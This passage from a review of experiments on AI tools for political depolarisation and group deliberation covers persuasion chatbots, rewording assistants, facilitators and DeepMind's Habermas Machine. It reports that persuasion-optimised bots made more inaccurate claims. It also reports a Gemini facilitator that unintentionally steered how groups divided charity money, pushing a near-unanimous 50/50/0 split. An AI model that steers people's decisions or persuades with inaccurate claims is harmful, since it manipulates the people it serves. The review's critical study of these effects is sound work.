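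Hruschka and Appel also varied the bot's conversational style. One version was blunt, a second hedged its claims and acknowledged the other person's points, and a third did this and also asked questions, as an active listener would. The blunt bot and the listening bot moderated opinions equally well. On a thermometer question about a person who would disagree with them, however, people who had talked to the listening bot became warmer by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the firefighter group, and by 0.55 compared with those who had talked to the blunt bot. The blunt bot thus left people colder on this measure than the firefighter group's small talk did. The second version, which appeared only in the first experiment, did no better than small talk.

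It is still unsettled whether hearing from a disliked opponent pushes people further away, an effect called negative influence. The blunt bot made people feel colder towards opponents, yet on average their opinions moved towards its position. That is some evidence against negative influence on opinions, although people may take bluntness less personally from a machine than from a member of the other party. Hruschka and Appel measured everything immediately after the chat, so how long either change lasted is unknown.

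Walter's results for feelings were weaker. In the Ukraine trial, people who had talked to the persuading bot reported understanding their opponents better but liked them no more. In the immigration trial, ratings of opponents rose by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale after the AI chat, just short of statistical significance, and fell by 2.7 after the chat with a human. People in the human group already knew they were about to meet a real person, and they began nine points warmer than the others, so part of the fall may only be that anticipation wearing off.

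### Making the user do the arguing

In the experiments described so far, the bots supplied the arguments. Teachers have long made students argue for a position they reject instead, on the theory that people find their own arguments the most convincing. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 527 Americans in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. Of these, 469 argued with GPT-5.1, either for or against their own view, and 58 wrote an essay without AI.

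Playing devil's advocate worked less well, at least at first. People who argued for their own view moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the other side than the devil's advocates did. The gap between their opinions of people who agreed with them and people who didn't also narrowed by 0.21 standard deviations more. This is probably because the bot always took the side opposite to the one the participant had to argue. It argued fluently against people defending their own view, but gave the devil's advocates better reasons for what they already believed. About one in six of the devil's advocates never managed to argue against their own view.

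Arguing for their own side with the bot moved people's positions 0.43 standard deviations more than writing an essay for it did. The effect on feelings narrowly missed significance in the same comparison, which is imprecise because there were only 58 essay writers, split between two tasks. When 350 of the participants returned two weeks later, the improvement in feelings had gone, although they were now asked about opponents on a new issue. The devil's advocates scored slightly higher on a general measure of seeing things from other people's point of view than they had at the end of the first session. Zhu and colleagues had not planned that analysis and treat it as a lead for further research.

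The gentlest method is for the chatbot to ask questions. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports two experiments with about 5,000 participants on deliberation.io, a platform for research on public deliberation. In a "Socratic" dialogue, the AI prompts people to give the arguments for their own position. In *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, Braley (2025) registered a trial on the same topic with the same kinds of tool. Its stated aim was to make participants' arguments more reflective and coherent.

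In one experiment, on gun restrictions for people with mental illness, the Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions more than reflective writing, an AI that helped people manage their emotions, or an AI that only corrected their grammar. The other experiment compared the dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. People with extreme views again became more moderate, gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest for abortion, where the parties had initially agreed most. After a month the results were mixed, and there was little change on issues people had not discussed.

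According to the transcript analysis, people's views became more moderate because they considered other perspectives more, not because of better arguments. This is a partial success for a tool meant to improve reasoning. Washington, D.C., deployed the platform in city proceedings in July 2025, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025).

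### A Republican who agrees with you

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tried to change how people see the parties. They reasoned that a conversation does little to change those views if the other person behaves as the stereotype predicts. A Democrat learns nothing new about Republicans from one who disagrees, but may reconsider after talking to a Republican who agrees or a fellow Democrat who disagrees.

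The conversation partners were all GPT-4.1 chatbots instructed to speak for one party or the other, and the 1,983 participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. Each participant chose an issue, wrote down their position, and had up to four exchanges with a bot that represented their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with them. The baseline was a bot from their own party that agreed with them.

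Compared with that baseline, the other-party bot that agreed narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 5.3 points, mainly because they warmed to the other party. The own-party bot that disagreed narrowed it by 3.1 points, mainly because they cooled towards their own. Neither bot changed people's positions on the issue. Kim and colleagues equate two points with about three years of growing animosity in the United States, so the larger effect would offset about eight years of it. A month later, neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The clearest lasting change was that people who had talked to the own-party bot that disagreed still placed their party further from their own views.

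The other-party bot that disagreed also narrowed the gap, by 3.0 points, which the theory does not predict. This effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only people who had correctly identified the bot's stance, and they suspect that the bot's civility was responsible. They also instructed the disagreeing bots, but not the agreeing ones, to correct the belief that opponents are more extreme than they are, which may also explain the effect. This correction is a separate treatment, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of surprise as cleanly as its design suggests.

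The agreeing bot claimed to speak for many Republicans, or many Democrats, whatever position the participant had written down. If few members of that party hold the position, the participant comes away with a warmer but less accurate view of the party.

### What moved, and for whom

| Experiment | Compared with | Issue positions | Feelings towards people | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter, Ukraine | A bot that confirmed existing views | Moved towards the middle | No clear warming | Positions still more moderate after a month |
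| Walter, immigration | Text, human persuaders | Similar movement in each format | Slightly warmer after the AI chat | Not measured |
| Hruschka and Appel | A chat about firefighters | Moved towards the middle | Warmer after the listening bot | Not measured |
| *Beyond argumentation* | Grammar correction and other tools | Extreme views moderated | More donations across party lines | Mixed after a month |
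| Zhu and colleagues | Essay writing | Moved most when people argued their own side | Improved most in the same group | Improvement in feelings gone after two weeks |
| Kim and colleagues | An own-party bot that agreed | No change | Gap between the parties narrowed | Mostly gone after a month |

Changes in opinion may last longer than changes in feeling. The Ukraine effect lasted a month, and Bermudez Schettino and colleagues describe an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which a chatbot argued people out of conspiracy theories and the effect lasted two months. When researchers followed up on improvements in feeling, these had mostly faded. There are too few experiments to be sure, but the pattern fits earlier research on depolarising treatments, in which nearly all of the added warmth had gone after two weeks.

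Warmer feelings do not seem to strengthen people's commitment to democracy either. Kim and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence or undemocratic practices. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people who argued for their own view with the bot ended up with less support for democratic norms than those who wrote an essay defending their view. However, many participants started at the top of that scale, so their scores had little room to rise.

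The experiments differ on who is easiest to influence. Walter found no significant difference between liberals and conservatives. Kim and colleagues found that Democrats responded to both kinds of surprise, but Republicans responded only to a Democrat who agreed with them. The Socratic dialogue worked mainly on people who were unsure of their views, seldom talked to people from the other party and tended to follow the lead of political elites. A tool that moderates only the views of the least committed people may do little to improve public debate.

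### The same method in other directions

The shifts towards the middle do not establish that these bots improve political debate, because most of these experiments recruited people with definite views and had a machine argue against them. Someone at the end of a scale can move in only one direction. A bot that argued for ending all aid to Ukraine would also appear to moderate opinion if a researcher tried it only on people who had answered 7, because those it persuaded to answer 5 would now be closer to the middle. The clearest finding from Walter's trials is that a chatbot can move people towards a position its designer has chosen, but this leaves open whether the midpoint is a legitimate choice.

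Research on political persuasion confirms that the method does not depend on a moderate target. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. The study covered about 91,000 conversations with participants in the United Kingdom, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the think tank AEI, describes other experiments in which bots argued for candidates in real elections. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the bots moved participants by about 10 points.

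Beckwith reports in *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots* that bots were persuasive mainly because of their instructions and their post-training, the extra training that a model gets after it has learned to write. These mattered more than the model's size or how far it tailored its case to the individual. After suitable training, small, freely available models could be as persuasive as large commercial ones. A public body that built a depolarising bot would therefore have no technical advantage over a party or a foreign government that wanted to use the same method for another purpose.

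Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the bots' claims and found that the methods that made the bots more persuasive also made them less accurate. Making many factual claims persuaded people whether or not the claims were correct, according to AEI. Walter reports that people who felt they had learned more also moved further towards the middle, and treats this as a sign that the information changed their views. That may be so, but the feeling of having learned is weak evidence that people were better informed. Walter limited the risk of inaccuracy by giving the bot fact-checked arguments, a precaution that someone who optimised a bot only to change opinions might drop.

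People also change their minds in a good debate because of what someone else has said, so these shifts are not necessarily mere persuasion. One way to tell the difference is to compare chatbots with deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens study balanced material and discuss it in groups. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* reports that people who discussed a policy with an AI tended to shift in the same direction as people who had discussed it in a deliberative poll, while a control group showed no such pattern. This suggests that at least some of the movement reflects reasons that people would also have found convincing in a fairer setting. This inference does not apply to a bot that holds back half the arguments, as Walter's did.

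The Socratic experiments are the best evidence that a chatbot can moderate views without advocating a position, since the bot asked people to make their own case. Participants also felt as much in control as those using the other tools. But questions can still be leading, and people can feel free while a tool steers them. A stronger test would put the same questions to people with moderate views and see whether they drift towards one side. In a different kind of exception, Kim and colleagues' bots changed people's feelings without changing their positions, so persuasion on the issue cannot explain the result, although the bots did influence what people believed about the parties.

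### Paid participants and helpful answers

Participants in any experiment may give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Walter argues that the Ukraine result, at about 0.42 standard deviations, is too large to be explained this way, because demand effects in economics experiments are typically 0.13. That comparison is not very reassuring, because those experiments did not include six minutes of advocacy for one answer. In Walter's trial, one bot recommended the middle option and the other encouraged people to keep their original answer, so participants in both groups who wanted to please the researcher would have widened the difference. The disguised follow-up is much stronger evidence against a demand effect, because people who did not connect it with the chat had no reason to try to please the researcher.

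Zhu and colleagues told participants they were helping to collect data for training AI. Kim and colleagues gave everyone the same task, so participants would have had to guess what effect each of the four bots was supposed to have. Kim and colleagues still regard their immediate results as an upper limit on any lasting change. Behaviour would be harder to fake, but the evidence on behaviour conflicts. The Socratic dialogue increased donations across party lines, while in Walter's immigration trial people in every group gave an opponent 20 to 25 cents out of a dollar, with no significant differences between groups.

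Paid samples cause other problems. Zhu and colleagues discarded 27 per cent of the completed responses to their first session for poor quality. A third of the remaining participants did not return for the second, and women and Republicans were more likely to drop out. People who answer surveys for money may also tolerate conversations they would otherwise abandon. Kim and colleagues measured satisfaction with the chat on a five-point scale. Compared with the own-party bot that agreed, average satisfaction was 0.80 points lower with the own-party bot that disagreed and 0.28 points lower with the other-party bot that agreed. Average trust in AI was also lower after people talked to either of these surprising bots.

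Walter's participants also enjoyed and trusted the persuading bot less than the confirming one. Outside an experiment, someone like Tom would have to choose to chat with a machine that disputes his views, when one that agrees with him is just as easy to find.

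## Experiments with machine help in conversations between people

A machine could also work inside the argument Tom is already having with Moira, so that he would not have to seek out a private chat with it. It could reword what he types, coach him beforehand, raise points that nobody in the thread has made, or chair the discussion. Researchers have tested all four roles in conversations between people. These experiments are closer to real online debate than the chatbot trials, although most participants were again paid strangers who talked for a few minutes. They also need more participants, because members of a group influence one another and a trial with hundreds of people may contain only a few dozen independent cases.

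### Kinder wording

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test, from October 2022. It paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun regulation for online chats on the subject. In some of the conversations, one of the two people had help from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When that person wrote a message of more than four words, the software held it back and offered three rewordings, and it did so again on every other turn. One rewording restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send a suggestion, edit it or keep the original message.

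People accepted 1,798 of the 2,742 suggestions, or about two thirds. Both totals may be double the correct figures, because the text analysis included 899 replaced messages, exactly half the number accepted. The proportion would be the same either way. The accepted versions contained more positive emotion, hedging and acknowledgement than the originals, and they stayed on the same topics.

People whose partner received at least one suggestion rated the quality of the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", a willingness to respect political opponents and let them make their case. The effect on reciprocity was about 6 points among those whose partner received all four planned suggestions. But only 44 per cent of participants were in chats that lasted that long, so the larger figure is a fair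 comparison only if the tool did not affect who kept talking. The people who used the tool did not rate the conversation more highly, but their reciprocity rose about as much as their partners' did.

Argyle and colleagues asked participants the same questions about gun policy before and after the chat. Views moved slightly on average, and no more with the assistant than without it. The researchers had predicted this and found it reassuring, since they wanted to improve conversations without persuading anyone. The result also means that the tool did not reduce issue polarisation. When the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found none of the other effects.

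GPT-3 is long outdated. A current model would write more natural suggestions, but it might also change more than the tone. Checking that a rewording stays on topic does not show that it preserves the opinion, and later research has found that LLMs can shift the opinion in posts they edit. There is also something odd about what the partners were rating, because a person can send "I can see you care a lot about this issue" with one click, without thinking about the other person's feelings.

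### Who stays in the group

Participants in that trial could not choose whom they talked to, but people online can leave a conversation they dislike. In *From Social Division to Cohesion with AI Message Suggestions in Online Chat Groups*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) let participants change groups. They ran 60 sessions with 557 people in total. In each session, small groups discussed a controversial topic for three minutes, and then everyone could stay, join another group or start a new one. This cycle ran four times.

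In a third of the sessions, people wrote without help. In another third, GPT-4o suggested messages that helped each person express their own position. In the rest, its suggestions also took account of the other group members' views and aimed at mutual understanding. Huq and colleagues call the first kind of help individual and the second relational.

Their main measure was assortativity, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when people share groups with those who agree with them. It fell by 0.135 with relational suggestions, meaning the groups became more mixed, while in the unassisted sessions it stayed level or rose slightly. Individual suggestions made no significant difference to assortativity, but they widened the distance between the views of different groups. The abstract's claim that individual assistance led people to segregate into like-minded groups is stronger than the main result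 supports.

Only about 6 per cent of people updated their stated position. People switched groups equally often in all three conditions, with about a third moving after each round, but the conditions differed in who ended up together. When people who stayed put had sent many friendly messages, their groups tended to become more varied. In the models of argument exchange, such mixing prevents camps from forming, but the sessions were too short to test whether it would do so here.

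GPT-4o also wrote 45 per cent of the messages in the individual condition and 37 per cent in the relational one. People sent 96 per cent of the suggestions they used unedited, and wrote about a quarter fewer messages of their own than people without help. Those who relied on suggestions most also posted most, which gave the machine's tone extra weight in the group. Some of the friendliness came from the participants, since the messages they wrote themselves were also more positive in the relational condition, but to some extent they were warming to messages GPT-4o had written for others.

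### Coaching before the discussion

One way around this problem is for the machine to help people before their discussion and take no part in the discussion itself. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), an end to federal funding for public broadcasting, or police use of live facial recognition.

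Before the discussion, about a third of the participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral. It asked what they thought, which of their beliefs they knew to be true and which they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Another third answered the same questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

The researchers then scored every relevant message for qualities such as how well it justified a position and whether it respected counter-arguments. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those whose members had written alone. Writing alone made no detectable difference to the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did. The chatbot improved discussion only in groups whose members disagreed.

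The same LLM, Google's Gemma 4, did both the coaching and the scoring, so it may have given higher scores to a style of argument that its coaching had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with those of a second Google model and checked a sample of 108 messages by hand. Agreement was good, which makes this bias less likely but does not rule it out.

Coaching did not change how far opinions moved overall, since people in all three conditions shifted by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, and in the same directions. Coached participants did more of their shifting before the discussion began. At that stage they also understood their opponents' reasons better than people who had watched the video, but after the discussion the difference was no longer significant. Talking to other people seems to have had much of the same effect as the chatbot. Opinions within groups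 drew closer in every condition, most of all after coaching, but the researchers report testing only the narrowing within each condition, not the differences between conditions.

### Supplying what nobody has said

If the argument models are right, like-minded groups may need counter-arguments rather than better manners or deeper reflection. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) describes a bot built to supply them. The researchers surveyed 66 experts to compile a list of arguments for and against using AI in healthcare. Groups of four or five people in Britain then discussed the question by text for ten minutes. At two, five and eight minutes, an LLM compared the conversation with the list and picked an argument that nobody had raised. The bot posted it with the words "Have you considered" and a brief explanation.

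In two preregistered trials, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, groups in which the bot appeared as a moderator raised 8 to 13 per cent more distinct arguments than groups without it, not counting the bot's own posts. That is between one and two extra arguments per group. The bot introduced three arguments, so participants taking up some of its suggestions could account for the whole increase. When the bot posed as an ordinary participant, it had a clear effect on the number of arguments each person raised in the first trial but not in the second.

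Some groups in the second trial saw the bot labelled as AI and others did not. The label made no significant difference to the number of arguments, which matters because laws such as the European Union's AI Act require disclosure. In the survey, an AI label did make people rate a facilitator less favourably. But *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* also reports that this aversion was much weaker among people who had been exposed to the AI facilitator, so people may be more suspicious of the idea of an AI facilitator than of an actual one.

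The bot did not make participation more balanced, and in the second trial people felt they had less opportunity to contribute. They also rated the discussion as less representative with three of the four versions of the bot, the opposite of what Vuk and colleagues had predicted. The researchers suggest that the bot's arguments sometimes interrupted an unrelated exchange, and that a list of mainstream arguments may have made people with fringe views feel less represented. None of their hypotheses concerned polarisation, and few people hold entrenched views on healthcare AI.

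In a Dutch experiment reported in *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran discussions of two contested climate policies: compulsory energy improvements to houses and more wind farms in the North Sea. They built profiles of typical citizens from a national survey of over 12,000 people. One of the two AIs worked out which kind of citizen was missing from the discussion and argued from that person's point of view, with evidence. The other summarised the discussion and looked for common ground.

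With the missing citizen, most groups became more moderate on average. With the summariser, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. The clearest case was a group in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. This is plausible, because a fair summary of a one-sided discussion is also one-sided. But the study had only 16 master's students, in four groups that each tried both tools. It included no discussions without AI, so the summariser may not have made anyone more extreme than talking alone would have. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive.

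A facilitator can also broaden a discussion by asking a new question. In "Dynamic Deliberation", a method from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, an AI drafts statements for participants to vote on between rounds, then proposes a focus for the next round to extend any emerging agreement. The working paper *Beyond Moderation* reports that this led to more nuanced conversations and to outcomes that participants preferred. The effects were strongest among people whose initial views were most extreme, but preferring an outcome does not mean that their opinions became more moderate.

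The position paper *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends such questions because they leave the substantive choices to the participants. This is only partly true, since whoever picks the next question also sets the agenda. Moira and Tom will probably reach different conclusions if a facilitator asks who should pay for dismantling the power station than if it asks how quickly the town can stop burning coal.

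### Knowing when to stay quiet

A bot that posts at fixed times will sometimes interrupt, but letting an LLM decide when to post may not help much. The July 2026 comparison by Tsirmpas and colleagues suggests this, because the LLMs called for intervention far more often than human experts did. They were especially likely to offer praise and encouragement. In 36 of the excerpts, not one expert agreed with the majority of the models. The clearest of these were passages in which people swapped stories and experiences, which the experts left alone because nothing was going wrong.

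In a second test, the models had to predict where a real facilitator had spoken. Some predicted an intervention nearly everywhere and others almost nowhere. A much smaller language model, which the researchers had trained on records of real facilitators, was more consistent, but when it predicted an intervention it was right only 32 to 42 per cent of the time, depending on the type of discussion. Neither test involved live conversations. Most of the LLMs were from 2024, and newer ones may time interventions better, but the disagreements among the experts suggest that there is often no single right moment for a model to learn.

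### Dividing real money

Most of these experiments asked people only for opinions and ratings. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, gave groups a decision with consequences, the division of $7,200 among nine charities. The 879 participants worked in groups of three over three rounds, each with three different charities. In each round, participants divided the budget privately, discussed it as a group by text for five minutes, and then privately divided it again. Groups that agreed more had a greater say over the final payout, so participants had a reason to converge.

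The first study, with 204 people, compared three LLMs that had only minimal instructions. The second, with 675 people in 225 groups, tested whether a facilitator helps. Each group had three rounds in random order: one without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with a facilitator that looked for particular problems, such as a silent member or an agreement that nobody had justified. Both facilitators ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025.

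Parisi and colleagues measured consensus with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard index of agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared difference between the percentages that members gave to the same charity. Dₑ is the average squared difference between all nine percentages in the group, whichever charity they were for. When everyone agrees, α is 1. When members agree no more than they would if someone had shuffled their percentages, it is about 0. The researchers then converted it to a score from 0 to 100:

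score = (300α + 100)/4

Suppose one member splits the money 60/20/20, another 20/60/20 and the third 40/40/20. Dₒ is 533 and Dₑ is 600, so α is 0.11 and the score is 33. If the first member then moves to 50/30/20 and the second joins the third at 40/40/20, α rises to 0.82 and the score to 87.

The index can understate agreement when a group favours an equal split. Three people who choose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 effectively agree, but they score 0 because the differences between them are as large as the differences between the charities. Simpler measures of distance that Parisi and colleagues tried showed no clear advantage for facilitation either.

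On average, groups in the second study scored about 51 at the start and about 80 at the end. Scores rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the problem-spotter, and neither facilitator differed significantly from having none. At least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended with a perfect score, so there was little left to improve.

### Feeling included

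When participants chose their favourite round, they picked facilitated rounds significantly more often than chance would predict. They often explained their choice by saying that the facilitator included everyone. Parisi and colleagues counted 196 such comments across the two types of facilitator and call this an "illusion of inclusion", because the facilitators did not make participation more equal.

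They measured inequality as the variance in the number of messages from each group member. The variance was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the problem-spotter. These differences are small, even though the problem-spotter invited quiet members to speak 251 times in 225 conversations. The three people together also sent slightly fewer messages, 14 per round instead of 15. The facilitators wrote far more in the first study, where Gemini produced over four times as many words as all three humans combined.

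The finding is weaker than its name suggests. Participation was fairly even to begin with, since a variance of 2.2 means that members typically sent about one and a half messages more or fewer than the average of five. People also mentioned feeling included only when explaining their preference. In the survey after each round, the average score for feeling heard was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind, and satisfaction with the outcome was 4.5 in all three conditions. Parisi and colleagues also write that participants trusted the facilitated process more, but the survey had no question about trust in the process, so this claim seems to rest on the same preferences.

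People liked a facilitator and praised its fairness even though neither the message counts nor their own ratings had improved. A company that relied on such praise would wrongly conclude that its tool made discussions more equal.

### Moving the money

Parisi and colleagues checked whether the facilitators steered groups by comparing the average share each charity received after discussion with and without a facilitator. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotter and 3.8 points less with the summariser. A typical charity received a third of the round's budget, so the larger drop is about a sixth of that. Neither facilitator was told to favour or disfavour any charity, and the summariser was told not to suggest allocations. The consensus score cannot detect such a shift, because it would be the same whether a group unanimously gave a charity 20 per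 cent or 25 per cent.

The transcripts suggest how this can happen without anyone intending it. Facilitators kept repeating the splits people had mentioned, which turned passing remarks into formal proposals. In one conversation from the first study, a participant had given two animal charities 40 per cent each and an orphans' charity 20. Another had split everything between the animal charities but offered to change. Gemini restated both options and asked whether the group wanted to leave anything for the orphans. After two more messages, it proposed a 50/50/0 split, with nothing for the orphans, and asked each person to confirm it. All three did. The group might have chosen this split anyway, since all three preferred animals, but the most extreme suggestion had become the default within about a minute.

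This analysis was exploratory, as the researchers had not designed the study to test for steering. Nine charities and two facilitators made 18 comparisons, of which about one would reach the usual threshold for significance by chance. The result for the Global Fund for Women met a much stricter threshold (p < 0.001), so the number of comparisons is unlikely to explain it. However, only about 75 groups discussed each charity under each condition, and the test overstated the certainty if it treated three people who had just agreed with each other as independent. It also compared final allocations rather than changes, so part of the gap could reflect what people preferred before they met the facilitator. A study designed to measure steering could settle this fairly easily.

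The experiment also had no human facilitator for comparison. Parisi and colleagues point out that hardly anyone would pay a professional to run a five-minute meeting, so no facilitator is the realistic alternative. But a human who summed up proposals might have anchored the group in the same way, which would make the problem summarising rather than AI. Longer discussions could weaken the effect by giving people time to object, or strengthen it by giving the facilitator more turns. Strangers choosing between good causes also have little reason to be hostile, so the null result on consensus may not apply to a bitter political dispute, where there is more room for improvement.

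### Better conversations, much the same opinions

The evidence is strongest for improvements in tone. Suggested messages made conversations friendlier in two separate experiments with different models, and coaching improved the quality of argument in a third. Some of that improvement comes from the model's own writing, because text analysis counts sentences written by GPT-4o as the participant's own. There is also fairly strong evidence that a bot can widen the range of arguments, though the gain is small.

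The evidence on whether machine help makes conversations more satisfying is mixed. People whose partners had help with their wording rated the conversation more highly, and participants who compared facilitated discussions with others preferred the facilitated ones. But round-by-round ratings in the charity experiment did not rise, and the argument bot made some people feel less represented. Making a conversation more pleasant may conflict with making it broader.

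There is much less evidence that machine help changes what people think or who gets to speak. Argyle and colleagues found no additional change in policy views, and Li, Qian and colleagues found the same total movement in opinion with and without coaching. Only one facilitator appeared to moderate opinions, and that was among 16 students. Neither the argument bot nor the charity facilitators made participation more equal, but both experiments paid people to take part, which may have kept quieter participants talking.

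These experiments leave affective polarisation largely untested, since none used the feeling thermometer as a main outcome. The closest measures were democratic reciprocity and empathy for opponents. The gain in reciprocity faded within three months, and most of the gain in empathy was gone by the end of the discussion. People on a real forum would see the same tool every day, which could renew these effects or teach them to ignore it. They would also be freer to refuse its suggestions, and even paid volunteers who had no history with each other turned down a third of the kinder wordings.

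## Experiments with machine-written group statements

A facilitator works while people are talking to each other, but an AI mediator can work without any conversation between them. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, the German theorist of public debate. Its participants never talk to each other. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, compare it to a "caucus mediator", who meets each party to a dispute in private before proposing terms.

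### From private opinions to a shared text

Participants usually worked in groups of five and spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first wrote a private paragraph, 65 words long on average, giving their opinion and reasons.

The machine consists of two language models, which DeepMind trained on data from earlier participants. The larger one takes in all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. The smaller one, called a personalised reward model, takes one person's opinion and one candidate statement and produces a score, r, for how far that person is likely to agree. DeepMind fitted these scores to rankings that real participants had given, using a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model:

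probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If both statements have the same score, the probability is 50 per cent. If A is one point ahead, it is 73 per cent.

The scores give a predicted ranking of all 16 statements for each group member. The machine counts these predicted rankings as ballots and returns the winner. It repeats the whole process to produce several winners, which the participants then rank themselves. Counting the participants' rankings under the same rule determines the group's statement.

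Next, each participant writes a private critique of the winning statement. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to draft new candidates, which the participants rank. Finally, they choose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

People vote only on a shortlist from simulated elections, in which the machine predicts their votes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that other systems ask people directly how much they like each statement, while this one infers it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that when the researchers tested versions of the machine with parts removed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed.

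### An election with three voters

Suppose Tom, Moira and the retired engineer each submit a view on the nuclear power station, and the machine drafts only three statements:

- A: Build the station, because emissions must fall quickly.
- B: Build it only with an independent inspector and a dismantling fund paid in advance.
- C: Decide nothing until an independent study of safety and costs is finished.

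The invented scores below show how far the model expects each person to agree, from 0 to 10.

| Statement | Tom | Engineer | Moira | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6.0 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 4 | 6.3 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.7 | 5 |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which uses only each person's ranking of the statements and compares the statements two at a time. Tom and the engineer both prefer A to B and to C, so A beats each by two votes to one and becomes the group statement. Moira's near-total rejection of A counts no more than a mild preference for the other two would.

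A rule that picks the highest average would choose B instead, because Moira gains more from the conditions than the two men lose. A rule that protects the least satisfied member, often called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, would choose C. Each rule can reasonably be considered fair, but they produce different results from the same three people's opinions.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. With three candidates, the Schulze method in effect ignores the narrowest of the three victories. If there are only three voters, every victory in the cycle is two to one, so the result is a tie.

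DeepMind chose the Schulze method partly because a language model tends to produce several versions of the same idea. Under an ordinary vote for a single favourite, two near-copies of A could split Tom's and the engineer's support, which the Schulze method prevents. Rankings also give people less to gain by exaggerating. If the machine averaged scores, Tom could make A win by seeming to like B less, so that his score for it was 6 instead of 8. Under the Schulze method that change would make no difference, because his ranking would stay the same.

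The method depends on accurate predictions. If the model wrongly ranked B above A for the engineer, B would win both its contests. An error about one person in a small group can therefore change the text that everyone sees, although the participants' later vote gives them some chance to correct it.

### Against human mediators

About 5,700 people in the UK took part in the project, and 2,473 of them supplied training data. The comparison with human mediators involved 439 people in 75 groups of about six. One randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator. That person received training, wrote a statement based on the others' opinions, and earned a bonus whenever the group liked that statement best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time.

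That lead is modest, and the human writers were amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words against 105), and people tended to favour longer statements, though they still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. This experiment left out the critiques.

A further 155 people, who had not been in the discussions, rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no more likely to summarise the opinions fairly or include the minority view. The article's summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. The closest result in the main text is that raters were less likely to think the machine's statement expressed its writer's own opinion.

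There is better evidence that the critiques improved the statements. In three experiments, participants chose the revised version 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have favoured the text they had put more work into, so Tessler and colleagues had another 245 participants write critiques and then compare new statements written with and without them. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

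### What "less divided" meant

The researchers measured division by asking people before and after the session whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". Their index was

group agreement = the gap between the percentage who agree and the percentage who disagree

On the index, a group of five that splits four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. Groups scored about 8 points higher on average after using the machine. One person joining the majority raises a group's score by 40 points, so the average gain is roughly equal to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of the three main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

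This index counts how many people are on each side but ignores how strongly they hold their views. If three people who slightly agree and two who slightly disagree all end up strongly agreeing, the group has become more extreme but, by this measure, less divided. The index also doesn't measure division among the wider public. If one group starts three to two in favour of the power station, another starts three to two against, and each unanimously adopts its majority's view, agreement within each group rises from 20 to 100, but the ten people overall remain evenly split. Argument-exchange models predict a similar result for like-minded camps.

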